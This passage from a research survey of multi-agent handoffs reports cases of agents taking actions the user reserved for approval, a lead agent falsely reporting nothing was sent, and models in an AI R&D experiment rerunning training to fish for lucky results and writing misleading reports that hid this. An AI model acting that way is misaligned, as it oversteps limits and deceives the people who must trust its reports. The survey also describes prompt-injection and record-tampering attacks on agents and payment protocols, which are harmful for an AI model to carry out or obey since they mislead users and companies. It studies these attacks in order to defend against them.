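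Copying the rule word for word into the agent's context after every compaction brought violations back to zero for all seven models. This added about 47 tokens, and the agents still completed 99% of the permitted tasks. The method works only for rules that someone can identify and quote in advance. Sometimes the writer does not yet know what will matter, and *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) examines this problem. In the cases where the loss was largest, the two strongest models in that study recovered 70% and 82% of it when they wrote each note from the full record instead of from the previous note.

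### How often this happens in real work

These experiments cannot show how often requirements get lost in deployed systems, because their designers chose how short the summaries were, how tight the deadlines were and how many requirements each task contained. The fixed lists of actions also left out things that can happen in a real company, such as an agent telephoning the security team or the accounts system rejecting the request.

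Records from real systems would help, but they rarely contain the correct answer. Wang and colleagues point out that a log may show what an agent disclosed without showing what the user wanted to keep private and from whom. Company rules are easier to test because someone has usually written them down. A company could take old vendor requests, have its orchestrator write new handoff records for them, and count how many of those records still forbid access before the review.

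## Experiments on taking over another agent's unfinished work

If the agent preparing the vendor's contract stops halfway, the agent that takes over receives the draft and some account of how it was written. Most experiments on this situation use programming tasks, because researchers can run hidden tests to check whether the second agent finished the job.

### What a successor can inherit

The successor nearly always gets the files that the first agent changed. Developers decide how much of that agent's history goes with them.

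| Passed on with the files | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Full history of messages, commands and outputs | A long text that the model processes again at every step | The successor follows the first agent's mistakes |
| Summary | One extra model call, then a short text | The summary omits a command, warning or rule |
| Log file holding the full history | A short start, but each look-up takes a step | The successor never opens the part that matters |
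| Nothing | The shortest start | The successor repeats old work, or trusts work that is wrong |

### The cost of rediscovery

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work a successor repeats when it gets only the files. They took 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, and interrupted Qwen3.6-27B at 181 points, such as just after its first edit or first test result. Three models then continued from the same files with different records. In the table, an event is one action by the model or one result from a tool, and each figure is a median.

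| Record | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma 4 31B | Devstral Small 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files only | 99 events, 46.4% solved | 49 events, 42.5% solved | 175 events, 34.3% solved |
| Full history | 41 events, 52.5% solved | 21 events, 49.2% solved | 73 events, 49.2% solved |
| Free summary | 53 events, 51.4% solved | 33 events, 44.2% solved | 123 events, 43.6% solved |
| Notes with fixed fields | 55 events, 50.8% solved | 39 events, 43.6% solved | 125 events, 44.8% solved |

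The full history made the first prompt about twelve times as long as the files-only prompt, but it reduced the total text the models processed by at least half because they needed far fewer steps. Success rates improved less, and only the full history raised them reliably for all three models. Summaries and notes did so only for Devstral.

The solved rates also overstate how often successors completed unfinished work. At 61 of the 181 points, the interrupted work was already correct, so the successor only had to leave it alone. At the 110 points where the work was incomplete but had broken nothing, successors solved 14% to 24% of tasks from the files alone, and 24% to 28% with the best record for each model.

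The fixed fields included the last test result, remaining doubts and the recommended next action. The notes helped when the crucial clue fitted one of these fields. In one task, they named the fault and the relevant test, and only the successor given those notes succeeded. In another, they left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and the successor using them failed, while successors given a summary or the full history succeeded.

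### Switching between cheap and capable models

Users often start a task with a cheap model and switch to a better one if the first struggles, or let a good model do the hard part and a cheap one finish. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, tested both directions on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They paired Claude Haiku 4.5 with the more capable Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol. They switched models at seven points, from the step by which 5% of the first model's solo runs on tasks of similar difficulty had ended to the step by which half had ended.

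Each cell below gives the share of tasks solved and the cost per task, both averaged over the seven points. The solo figures differ between columns because each column includes only tasks that lasted long enough for a switch.

| | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model alone | 60.7%, $0.40 | 58.7%, $0.06 | 54.6%, $0.41 | 63.6%, $0.05 |
| Capable model alone | 79.2%, $0.72 | 83.7%, $0.47 | 75.8%, $0.85 | 85.8%, $0.47 |
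| Full history | 69.2%, $1.61 | 67.5%, $0.36 | 65.6%, $0.51 | 81.0%, $0.41 |
| Summary by the outgoing model | 71.8%, $0.75 | 68.8%, $0.27 | 66.8%, $0.52 | 79.8%, $0.43 |
| Summary by the incoming model | 69.6%, $0.98 | 68.8%, $0.43 | 63.7%, $0.53 | 80.4%, $0.42 |
| Changed files only | 72.4%, $0.81 | 79.7%, $0.50 | 60.9%, $0.59 | 75.4%, $0.43 |
| Discard the work, restart with the capable model | 79.2%, $0.90 | 83.7%, $0.51 | – | – |

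With Haiku's full history, Opus solved ten percentage points fewer tasks than it did alone, at more than twice the cost. Discarding Haiku's work and starting again would have been cheaper and more successful. Much of the expense came from the long history, which made each Opus step cost 2.2 times as much as with Haiku's summary. Sol also did much worse with Luna's full history than alone, although at a lower cost. Both Opus and Sol solved more tasks when they received the changed files without the history.

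In the opposite direction, removing Opus's history lowered Haiku's success rate by about five points, and Luna's success rate fell by a similar amount without the history. Haiku also took 1.6 times as many steps after the switch without the history as it did with a summary from Opus.

In the Claude pair, tasks succeeded more often when the outgoing model wrote the summary than when its successor did. The difference was 2.2 points when Haiku handed over to Opus and 3.0 points when Opus handed over to Haiku, so knowing the work apparently mattered more than being the better model. In the GPT pair, authorship made no clear difference to success, and Ganz and colleagues decline to draw a general rule. When the successor was the capable model, however, having the cheap model write the summary cost considerably less in both families.

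The experiment included only one run of each task per set-up, so it does not show how much results would vary between runs. The kind of task also matters. In conversations where the user revealed the requirements bit by bit, switching from Haiku to Opus recovered 86% of the quality gap between them, compared with 31% for the reverse switch. Only the model that finished the conversation had all the requirements.

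### A history the successor can look up

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared giving the successor the full history with giving it a log file that records each turn's commands and their output. With the log file, the successor starts with the original task and an instruction to look at the last entries first, then searches the rest if it needs to. The cheap model was Qwen3.8-27B, and the capable ones were GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The switch came 30% or 75% of the way through the first model's run.

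When Qwen handed over to a capable model, the log file led to a higher success rate than the full history in ten of twelve comparisons and tied in one. It was also cheaper in eleven. In one set of programming tasks, Kimi K3 took over at the 75% point. With the full history, it solved 37.2% of tasks for $5.76 each, and with the log it solved 50.4% for $2.52 each. Even with the log, it solved far fewer tasks than Kimi K3 working alone, which solved 73.5% for $4.73 each.

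When the capable model went first, whether the full history or the log worked better depended on which model it was. After GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3, Qwen did at least as well with the full history as with the log in every comparison. After GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen did better with the log in three of four comparisons. Li, Jiang and colleagues suggest that Sol's history offers less guidance because its full reasoning is hidden.

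According to both studies, a capable model should not be given a cheap model's whole history, and switching from a capable model to a cheap one is usually better value than the reverse. *Handoff Debt* seems to contradict the first point, since every successor there did best with the full history. But its models were closer in size, and they were instructed to treat the history as evidence to verify. In the main experiment by Ganz and colleagues, the successor was not told that another model had written the history. Adding such a notice raised Opus's success by only about one point, so the difference between the models may matter more.

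Timing also matters when switching to a cheap model. Successful handoffs tended to come after the capable model had produced something substantial, tested it and narrowed the remaining work to a specific repair or check. Models timed the handoff poorly. When Li, Jiang and colleagues described these signs to the working model and asked it to hand over when they appeared, Kimi K3 never handed over and GLM-5.3 did so in 6 of 113 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol always handed over, but this saved only 30% of the cost.

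They therefore trained a small separate model, AgentBaton, to decide when to hand over the work. It cut average costs by 65.9% across 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks. They counted Qwen as free in this figure because it can run on a company's own computers. In 10 of the 22 combinations of model pair and benchmark, success fell by at least 5% relative to the capable model working alone.

### Work that only looks finished

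*SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 198 cases in which an agent had submitted its work as complete but hidden tests still failed. Each successor agent received the original request and the changed files, with no sign that anything was wrong. The five successors, including GPT-6-Sol and Gemini-3.8-Flash, had solve rates 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower than they did from a clean start.

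In the repository tasks, 59% to 88% of each successor's failed runs ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. The successors usually inspected the existing changes and kept them without comparing them to the request. In the vendor's case, a successor that finds a contract that looks complete might polish the wording and not check whether the access date is allowed.

This helps explain why passing on only the files worked for Opus and Sol. Ganz and colleagues interrupted the first model midway and told the successor to continue solving the task, which suggested that pieces might be missing.

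### A field name lost in a paraphrase

The experiments so far concern full transfers, but delegation can lose details too. In *AppSci-Bench*, Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) found one detail whose loss can be counted with code. They had seven models build small business agents. An orchestrator gathered the requirements and wrote instructions for a coding worker, which saw nothing else. The orchestrator's own instructions stated that attached documents would arrive in a field called `file_data`.

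In one case, Claude Opus 4.8 had to build an agent that checks documents against company policy. The orchestrator told the worker that the text was "whatever is in the input". The worker wrote code that looked for fields called `content`, `data` and `b64`, so the finished agent never received the document it was supposed to check.

The orchestrator lost the field name in this way in 29 of 292 builds, or 9.9%. Only three of the seven tasks involved attachments, and each model built those 18 times in total:

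| Model | Builds that lost the field name |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | 0 of 18 each |
| Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 4 of 18 each |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 18 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 18 |

The policy-checking task accounted for 24 of the 29 losses. Its builds averaged 0.18 out of 1 when the name was lost and 0.44 otherwise. Weaker models lost the name more often, which probably explains some of that gap. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the worker the specification as a file instead of a paraphrase. That would preserve exact names, but they suspect that the orchestrator also drops other context that is harder to count, such as business rules and the user's answers.

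### Which tasks divide cleanly

The orchestrator can avoid some of these losses by splitting the job in a better place, or not splitting it at all. In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) base this decision on how the steps depend on one another. Two steps are linked if the later one would go wrong without the earlier one's output. They propose dividing the job at *bridge edges*, which are links whose removal would separate the steps into two unconnected groups.

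Here is the test applied to a slightly larger version of the vendor job:

| Step | Depends on |
|---|---|
| 1. Find the review date | – |
| 2. Choose the access date | 1 |
| 3. Write the contract | 1, 2, 6 |
| 4. Find the vendor's tax status | – |
| 5. Work out the tax due | 4 |
| 6. Write the payment clause | 4, 5 |

The only bridge edge runs from step 6 to step 3, so a worker can handle steps 4 to 6 and return a payment clause. Steps 1 to 3 should stay with one agent because each is linked to the other two, so removing any single link leaves them connected. The original vendor job split this group by giving the access date to one worker and the contract dates to another.

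Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing multi-agent methods and with their own method, SAIGE, which starts a worker only where it predicts a bridge edge. These are the scores out of 100 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Type of task | Single agent | Existing multi-agent methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line work | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Building a code repository | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
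| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

GPT-5.6 Luna showed much the same pattern. Programming steps often depend on results from much earlier, so dividing them tended to hurt performance. Research and everyday tasks were easier to divide. Allowing more agents did not always help. On everyday tasks, SAIGE's score peaked at 71.8 with a limit of four agents and fell to 64.0 with a limit of six.

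An orchestrator has to guess how the parts of a task are linked before the work begins, and one wrong guess can keep the agents from finishing. In one task, agents had to make the game *Doom* run on a simulated processor. They missed the link between the simulator's memory layout and the build settings. One agent kept adjusting the wrong settings while another kept rebuilding and testing, and neither could finish.

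### What passing the tests leaves out

A hidden test checks the finished work, so an agent can break a limit along the way and still pass. In the vendor job, a test might confirm that the accounts work and the contract is complete without checking whether the engineers got access before the review.

*Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) scored successors on such details. It used 739 synthetic tasks to check whether the successor kept earlier decisions, used updated facts and avoided repeating completed actions, such as changing the address on an order twice. With the full history, GPT-5.4 met 94.5% of the criteria on average but met all of them in only 57.9% of tasks. Kimi K2 met all of them in 42.2%. Some criteria concern the requested output, so a failure doesn't always mean that the successor broke a limit.

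All six models in that study met every criterion more often with the full history than with a shorter structured record. This complicates the advice to drop a cheap model's history. In the programming experiments, the successor always received the original task, which stated everything the tests would check. But if an employee adds "no access before the review" halfway through a conversation, that rule is in the history, and a successor that gets only the files won't see it.

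## Experiments on signed and machine-checked requirements

Copying a rule word for word, or restoring it to a damaged record, works well when someone already knows which rule matters. Chen and colleagues tested a system in which a model has to find the rules itself. Ordinary code then protects the list of rules and checks the final decision against it.

### From a sentence to a check

Suppose the employee's request contains the sentence "Remote access is allowed only after a security review." The access worker decides a setting called `march_access`, which is 1 if the engineers get in on 1 March. The contract worker decides `early_review`, which is 1 if the vendor must pass its review before that date. The rule goes through these steps:

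1. *Quote.* The orchestrator, the only agent that reads the request, copies the sentence exactly.
2. *Translate.* It adds a condition that code can test: if `march_access` is 1, `early_review` must be 1.
3. *Filter.* Code drops the item if the quote does not appear in the request or the condition is malformed.
4. *Sign.* Code signs the finished list with a key that no model ever sees.
5. *Verify.* Code checks the signature when the list arrives. If it does not match, the system abstains before any worker starts.
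6. *Test.* The workers propose their settings and the merger combines them. Code tests the combined decision against every condition on the list.
7. *Repair once.* If a condition fails, the merger sees which rules it broke and may try again. If the new decision also fails, the system abstains.

A condition can compare a setting with a fixed number, limit a sum, or combine such statements with "if", "and", "or" and "not". It cannot directly compare two dates, so the vendor rule needs yes-or-no settings.

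Chen and colleagues designed the test requests to be confusing. Each contained two binding rules, preferences that conflicted with one of them, background sentences, and a withdrawn draft that looked like a rule. The researchers preregistered the study, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before calling any model. They added some parts, including the tests on other models, after seeing the first results.

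### What checking adds and what signing adds

The table shows the share of unsafe commits with Qwen3-8B. Each figure covers 48 runs. In the last three columns, an attacker alters the record on its way to the other agents, plants a false "policy lookup" result in one worker's input, or plants a note telling the merger that the rule is only advisory.

| Handoff | No attacker | Record altered | False notice to worker | False notice to merger |
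|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 62.5% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Structured record | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Structured record, model checker | 18.8% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Unsigned list, checked by code | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed list, checked by code | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |

Across the three attacks, unsafe commits fell from 69.4% with the structured record to 9.0% with the signed list. Structure alone made little difference. When there was no attacker, the large drop came from testing the decision in code, and adding a signature did not change it.

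The signature mattered only when an attacker altered the record. Without a signature, the attacker could replace both the quote and the condition, and the code then tested the decision against the forged condition. In the vendor's case, the attacker could change "only after" to "ideally after" and attach a condition that is always true, so the code would approve access on 1 March.

The gain in safety came mostly from abstentions, which made up 39.6% of runs with the signed list and no attacker. Even with an explicit list, the merger broke a rule in 64.6% of its first decisions when the list was unsigned and there was no attacker.

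When an attacker altered the signed list, abstentions rose to 97.9%. An attacker who only wants to stop the company's work can therefore do so by changing one character in every list.

### Code against a model checker

Chen and colleagues also had a model checker judge the decisions made with signed lists, without letting its verdicts affect the outcome. It received the same list and decision as the code. Of 61 first decisions that broke a rule after one of the false notices, the code flagged 78.7% and the model checker 59.0%. In a separate set of 28 correct decisions, the model checker's false-alarm rate was 43 percentage points higher than the code's.

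The code missed a fifth of the bad decisions because it can enforce only what is on the list. When the researchers replaced the orchestrator's list with a correct one, unsafe commits fell to zero under every attack, and with no attacker, conformant commits rose from 43.8% to 60.4%.

A model checker that controlled the outcome often approved decisions that fitted the attacker's version of the rule, because it read the altered record. It also used more tokens. With no attacker, the structured record with a model checker used 1.52 times as many tokens as the record alone, compared with 1.22 times for the unsigned list checked by code.

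A stronger checker or a better prompt might narrow the gap, but the study tested neither. The comparison also covers only rules that fit the simple conditions above, so it gives no reason to prefer code for a contract clause that requires "adequate" security.

### Models that rarely break the rules

Qwen3-8B often broke rules, so there were many violations for the checks to catch. Chen and colleagues repeated part of the study with gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b on 36 tasks each, and with GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, on 12 tasks.

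| | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe commits, no attacker** | | | |
| Structured record | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0% |
| Signed list | 11.1% | 16.7% | 8.3% |
| **Conformant commits, no attacker** | | | |
| Structured record | 97.2% | 91.7% | 100% |
| Signed list | 63.9% | 77.8% | 91.7% |
| **Unsafe commits, record altered** | | | |
| Structured record | 83.3% | 100% | 58.3% |
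| Unsigned list | 50.0% | 91.7% | 75.0% |
| Signed list | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With no attacker, all three models did slightly worse with the signed list. The first two models each made unsafe commits in three more tasks, and GPT-5.6-luna in one more, so the increase could be chance. The loss of useful work is clearer for gpt-oss-20b, which failed to produce a usable list in 8 of its 36 tasks. In five of those, the filter dropped every item, and in the other three, the code could not read the model's output.

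For these models, the argument for a signed list depends on the risk of tampering. A company whose agents pass records only within its own well-protected software might lose more useful work than it gains in safety from using one.

### Detecting changes without a secret key

A signature requires a secret key, which someone has to create, store and replace. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending each message by several routes instead, such as gateways run by different companies.

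Suppose the orchestrator uses five routes. Three carry the full message and its hash, and the other two carry only the hash. The receiver accepts the message if at least three of the five hashes match. An attacker who controls two routes can change the message and calculate a new hash, but only two hashes would match the changed message. The receiver can still recover the original from an honest route and continue the work. With a signature alone, the receiver would know only that someone had changed the text.

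In tests with five routes, attacks never succeeded when the attacker controlled two routes and always succeeded when it controlled three. Lun and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from the design. Their test routes all shared one backend, so the experiment could not show whether real routes fail independently. If one provider carries three of the five routes, an attacker only needs to compromise that provider. Splitting the routes two, two and one among three providers prevents this, unless two providers secretly rent the same equipment.

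MIRROR also assumes that the sender and receiver are honest. Lun and colleagues compared it with a model that judged each message, but not with signatures. In the CAMEL agent framework, the judge stopped every attack but blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs. In AutoGen, it stopped nearly every attack and blocked no harmless outputs. So a model judge can be much less useful in one system than in another, even when it catches attacks about equally well. In a third test, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the judge used 35 times as many tokens as MIRROR.

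### A mistake with a valid signature

Neither a signature nor a vote between routes can correct a list that was wrong when the orchestrator sent it. Even with no attacker, Qwen3-8B's lists correctly stated the rule each task targeted in only 80.9% of cases. A more common error was to turn preferences into rules. Of the 139 items that passed the filter, 54 were preferences. In the vendor's case, the orchestrator might list "from 1 March if possible" as binding. If the vendor cannot pass its review by then, no decision satisfies the whole list and the system abstains unnecessarily.

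An attacker can cause such errors deliberately. Chen and colleagues added one line to the text that the orchestrator reads before it writes the list. The line withdrew the targeted rule, rewrote it or told the orchestrator to leave it out. The filter did not help, because the added line was part of the received request and the orchestrator could quote it word for word.

| Signed list | Unsafe commits, no attacker | Unsafe commits, one added line |
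|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.6% | 37.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 11.1% | 63.9% |
| gemma-4-12b | 16.7% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 8.3% | 75.0% |

Every unsafe commit in the last column came from a list that was already corrupt when the code signed it. The models that had best followed the rules without an attacker were more vulnerable here than Qwen3-8B. The three attacks were fixed and simple, and a determined attacker could probably do better.

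### Checking the list before signing it

Chen and colleagues then wrote a set of checks to run just before signing. One check requires each binding item to quote a sentence containing a word such as "must" or "only". Another catches omissions by requiring a valid item on the list for every sentence in the request that contains such a word, unless the sentence also contains a phrase such as "withdrawn" or "not a requirement". If an attacker gets the orchestrator to leave out the security review, this check detects the omission because the employee's sentence contains the word "only".

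When applied to the recorded runs, these checks blocked all 76 unsafe commits that the added line had caused or allowed in the three main models. The omission check failed in every case. Labelling which text came from the user and which was forwarded did not change the result.

The checks also refused 45.8% of requests with no attacker for Qwen3-8B, 11.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 22.2% for gemma-4-12b. Most of these refusals blocked no useful work. Of the 34 refused requests, 16 would have ended in an unsafe commit, 13 in no action, and five in a conformant commit, four of them with Qwen3-8B.

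This is a best case, because the researchers took some of the words for their checks from the attacks. An attacker could also have the orchestrator quote the right sentence but attach the wrong condition. For the vendor, the list might pair the quote "only after a security review" with a condition that requires `early_review` to be 0. The checks do not compare the sentence's meaning with the condition's value, so this would pass. Chen and colleagues recommend that a person confirm any rule that authorises an irreversible action, but they did not test this.

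### Signed payments and the choices behind them

Online payments have the same problem. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent buy things for a user and uses signatures to prove what the user authorised. In April 2026, Google contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

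*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) explains how version 0.2 of AP2 works. In AP2, a *mandate* is a signed authorisation. A *checkout mandate* proves to the seller that the user authorised the purchase, and a *payment mandate* proves to the payment companies that the user authorised the charge. Both contain a hash of the final order, which the seller has signed, so nobody can use the payment mandate for a different order.

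If the user is present, they approve both mandates on a screen that no language model controls. If not, they sign *open* mandates in advance that set limits, such as a maximum price and a list of permitted sellers. The agent later signs *closed* mandates for a specific order, and the seller and payment companies check that the order falls within the limits.

AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model reads. It therefore treats every agent as a potential attacker. But AP2's signatures do not cover the product descriptions, tool results and messages that lead an agent to choose an order. Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high-risk in at least one type of deployment. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own and demonstrated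 attacks covering all eight.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) measures how often a dishonest seller could exploit this gap using only the text of a product listing. The experiments used AP2's sample software and the small Gemini models associated with it.

| What the seller's text does | Model | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the agent to look up another user's payment methods | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 90% of 50 |
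| Tells the agent to alter the order, for example by adding an item | gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 56% of 50 |
| Makes a false claim that favours a dearer product | gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 73.3% of 90 |

The first two rates come from the last of three rounds in which the researchers improved the wording. In the first round, the attacks succeeded 32% and 14% of the time.

Code can stop both attacks because they leave evidence. Louck and colleagues replaced the user's identity in the payment lookup with a token tied to the current session, so the agent could no longer name another user. They also compared every line of the order with the listing the agent had displayed. In their tests, these measures blocked both attacks and raised no false alarms.

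The false claim leaves no such evidence. Suppose the company's agent is buying software from the vendor and reads a false claim in the listing that the standard licence has been discontinued and replaced by the premium one. The agent orders the premium licence at its advertised price. Every signature is valid, and the order matches the listing. The checks accepted the order in all 68 successful attacks of this kind.

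Some models resisted the false claim much better than others. It succeeded between 23.3% and 73.3% of the time across 17 Google models, 41.1% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 1.2% with Claude Opus 5. Claude Opus 5 questioned the claim or offered to check it with the seller. But a protocol's designers cannot choose which model each company uses.

Louck and colleagues therefore added a rule requiring the user to confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. It flagged all 68 attacks. Among 24 honest purchases where the more expensive product was the right choice, it required confirmation for all 16 without a stated budget and none of the eight with one. The rule cannot help if the seller matches the lowest price or the user approves the request without reading it.

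### Going back to the original request

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways to enforce limits during delegation, either keeping them outside the chain of agents or passing them along it. The 600 office tasks involved no attacker. In each task, the agents had tools for the work the user wanted, such as drafting a referral letter, and tools for actions the user had reserved for later approval, such as faxing the letter.

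The rate of reserved actions depended heavily on how the agents were arranged. Averaged over five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, a network of equal agents in 0.7%, and a hierarchy of supervisors in 11.7%. The hierarchy's rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three, although the deeper hierarchies also made more tool calls. Hierarchies completed 97.1% of tasks, compared with 86.1% for the networks.

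In one run, a school had asked a clinic for a child's immunisation record, and the user wanted a nurse to review it before anyone sent it. The lead agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed this requirement on correctly, but a supervisor running GPT-5.4 Nano forwarded an empty message to two workers, and both sent the record to the school. The lead agent then reported that nothing had been sent.

When an agent lost the limit, it did so at the first handoff 88% of the time. Teams made up entirely of GPT-5.6 Sol lost it in about 45% of runs but rarely took a reserved action. When Sol led a hierarchy of cheaper Nano agents, reserved actions occurred in 24.9% of tasks, compared with 1.0% for Sol alone and 9.4% for Nano alone. The Nano agents acted on instructions from which Sol had already dropped the limit, so a company that tested each model separately would not have predicted the higher rate.

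In the defence that Xu and colleagues call *Source*, a separate agent reads only the original request and the tool descriptions. It marks each tool as allowed now, allowed after approval or forbidden. The system checks every later call against these rules, whatever the handoff records contain. In *Chain*, agents pass the rules along with the task, and each agent may tighten but never loosen them. This is the same principle as granting a delegate a subset of the delegator's permissions.

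| Model | Reserved actions: no defence, Source, Chain | Tasks completed: no defence, Source, Chain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.5%, 5.1%, 0% | 94.0%, 94.7%, 87.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 8.6%, 3.1%, 0% | 94.9%, 93.0%, 65.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.2%, 2.0%, 0% | 90.1%, 91.2%, 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2%, 5.2%, 0.2% | 84.5%, 80.4%, 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.6%, 0.4%, 0% | 94.7%, 93.5%, 86.7% |
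| Sol leading Nano | 12.5%, 2.0%, 0% | 94.2%, 89.7%, 57.9% |

Chain prevented almost every reserved action but also blocked a lot of permitted work, because agents could not predict which tools the next agent would need and removed too many. The subset rule guarantees that permissions never grow, but it allows agents to remove so many that the job fails.

Source looks less safe in the table than it might be in practice, because the experiment had no live user and the system automatically approved every confirmation request. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the results as if a user had refused every request, reserved actions fell to 0.1% or less for every model. Completion fell by about one percentage point or less in five of the six configurations, and by 5.8 points for GPT-5.6 Sol.

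Source still depends on a model reading the request correctly. The model did this well in these tests, where the rules allowed at least 95% of the calls the work required and stopped at least 98% of the reserved ones. But none of the requests contained a planted false line, the attack that corrupted many of the signed lists.

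## Tests of the checks applied to returned work

A contract can meet every requirement on a signed list and still name the wrong vendor or misstate the price. The orchestrator or merger has to check the work itself to catch such errors. The table lists six kinds of check, roughly in order of how much passing each one establishes, with examples from the vendor job.

| Check | What a pass establishes | An error it catches | An error it passes |
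|---|---|---|---|
| Right format | The result has the required fields | The review date is missing | The review date is false |
| Supporting sources | The cited documents back the claims | The worker cites another vendor's review | The cited register entry is out of date |
| Passing tests | The work behaves correctly in the cases tried | An engineer can log in before the review | An engineer can log in to a server that no test tries |
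| Approval by a model checker | Another model finds that the work meets the criteria | A clause promises access "pending review" | A flaw that the worker and the checker both overlook |
| Independent repetition | A second worker gets the same result from scratch | One worker mistypes a date | Both workers confuse two vendors with similar names |
| Formal proof | A stated property holds in every case | A rare combination of dates opens access too early | The stated property is not the rule the company meant |

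A company may need several of these checks at once. For example, two workers can agree on the right date but both return it in a format the accounts system cannot read.

### A worker's report on its own work

Accepting the worker's word that the job is done takes the least effort. That report is informative only if the worker reports something different when it fails. Suppose 10% of results are bad, and the worker reports success on 98% of the good ones and 90% of the bad ones. Then 9.3% of the results reported as successes are still bad.

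*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes misleading reports in an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU hours to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared their results with those of SDPO, a technique that human researchers had published but neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15% of SDPO's gains after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

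The models' write-ups gave a better impression of their work than the transcripts did. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. If such a method has a 10% chance of beating the baseline in each run, it has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs. In the transcripts, both models recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

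The write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or drew on existing work. Most of this was misleading because of what it left out, so a checker that looked only for false sentences could have approved it. Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently. Whichever it was, the researchers had to check every result themselves. The experiment covered one research problem, so it does not show how often agents' reports are misleading in general.

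### Format rules and cited sources

Checkers that follow simple rules often reject good work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to reward models during training. Many of these checkers compare an answer with a known correct one, and a checker that matches text exactly would treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the correct one. The audit also found that one set of rules accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct number was 10,000 or more.

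Checking a citation means judging whether the source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. A page about the vendor's security certificate is relevant to the review but does not show that the vendor passed it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 624 examples of each judgement, and no model was best at both.

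A source that supports a claim can also be wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a worker and a checker that agree because both rely on the same outdated source. A checker is most useful when it reads evidence the worker did not use, such as the security team's own register.

### What passing tests establishes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults in the tests or the description. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name not given in the task, so correct solutions without that function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description did not include.

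OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the 500, but the audit did not cover the 362 problems outside this group.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. In one task, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions asked for one space but the hidden test expected two. Other tests were too weak to catch incomplete fixes. Human reviewers chose this fault most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

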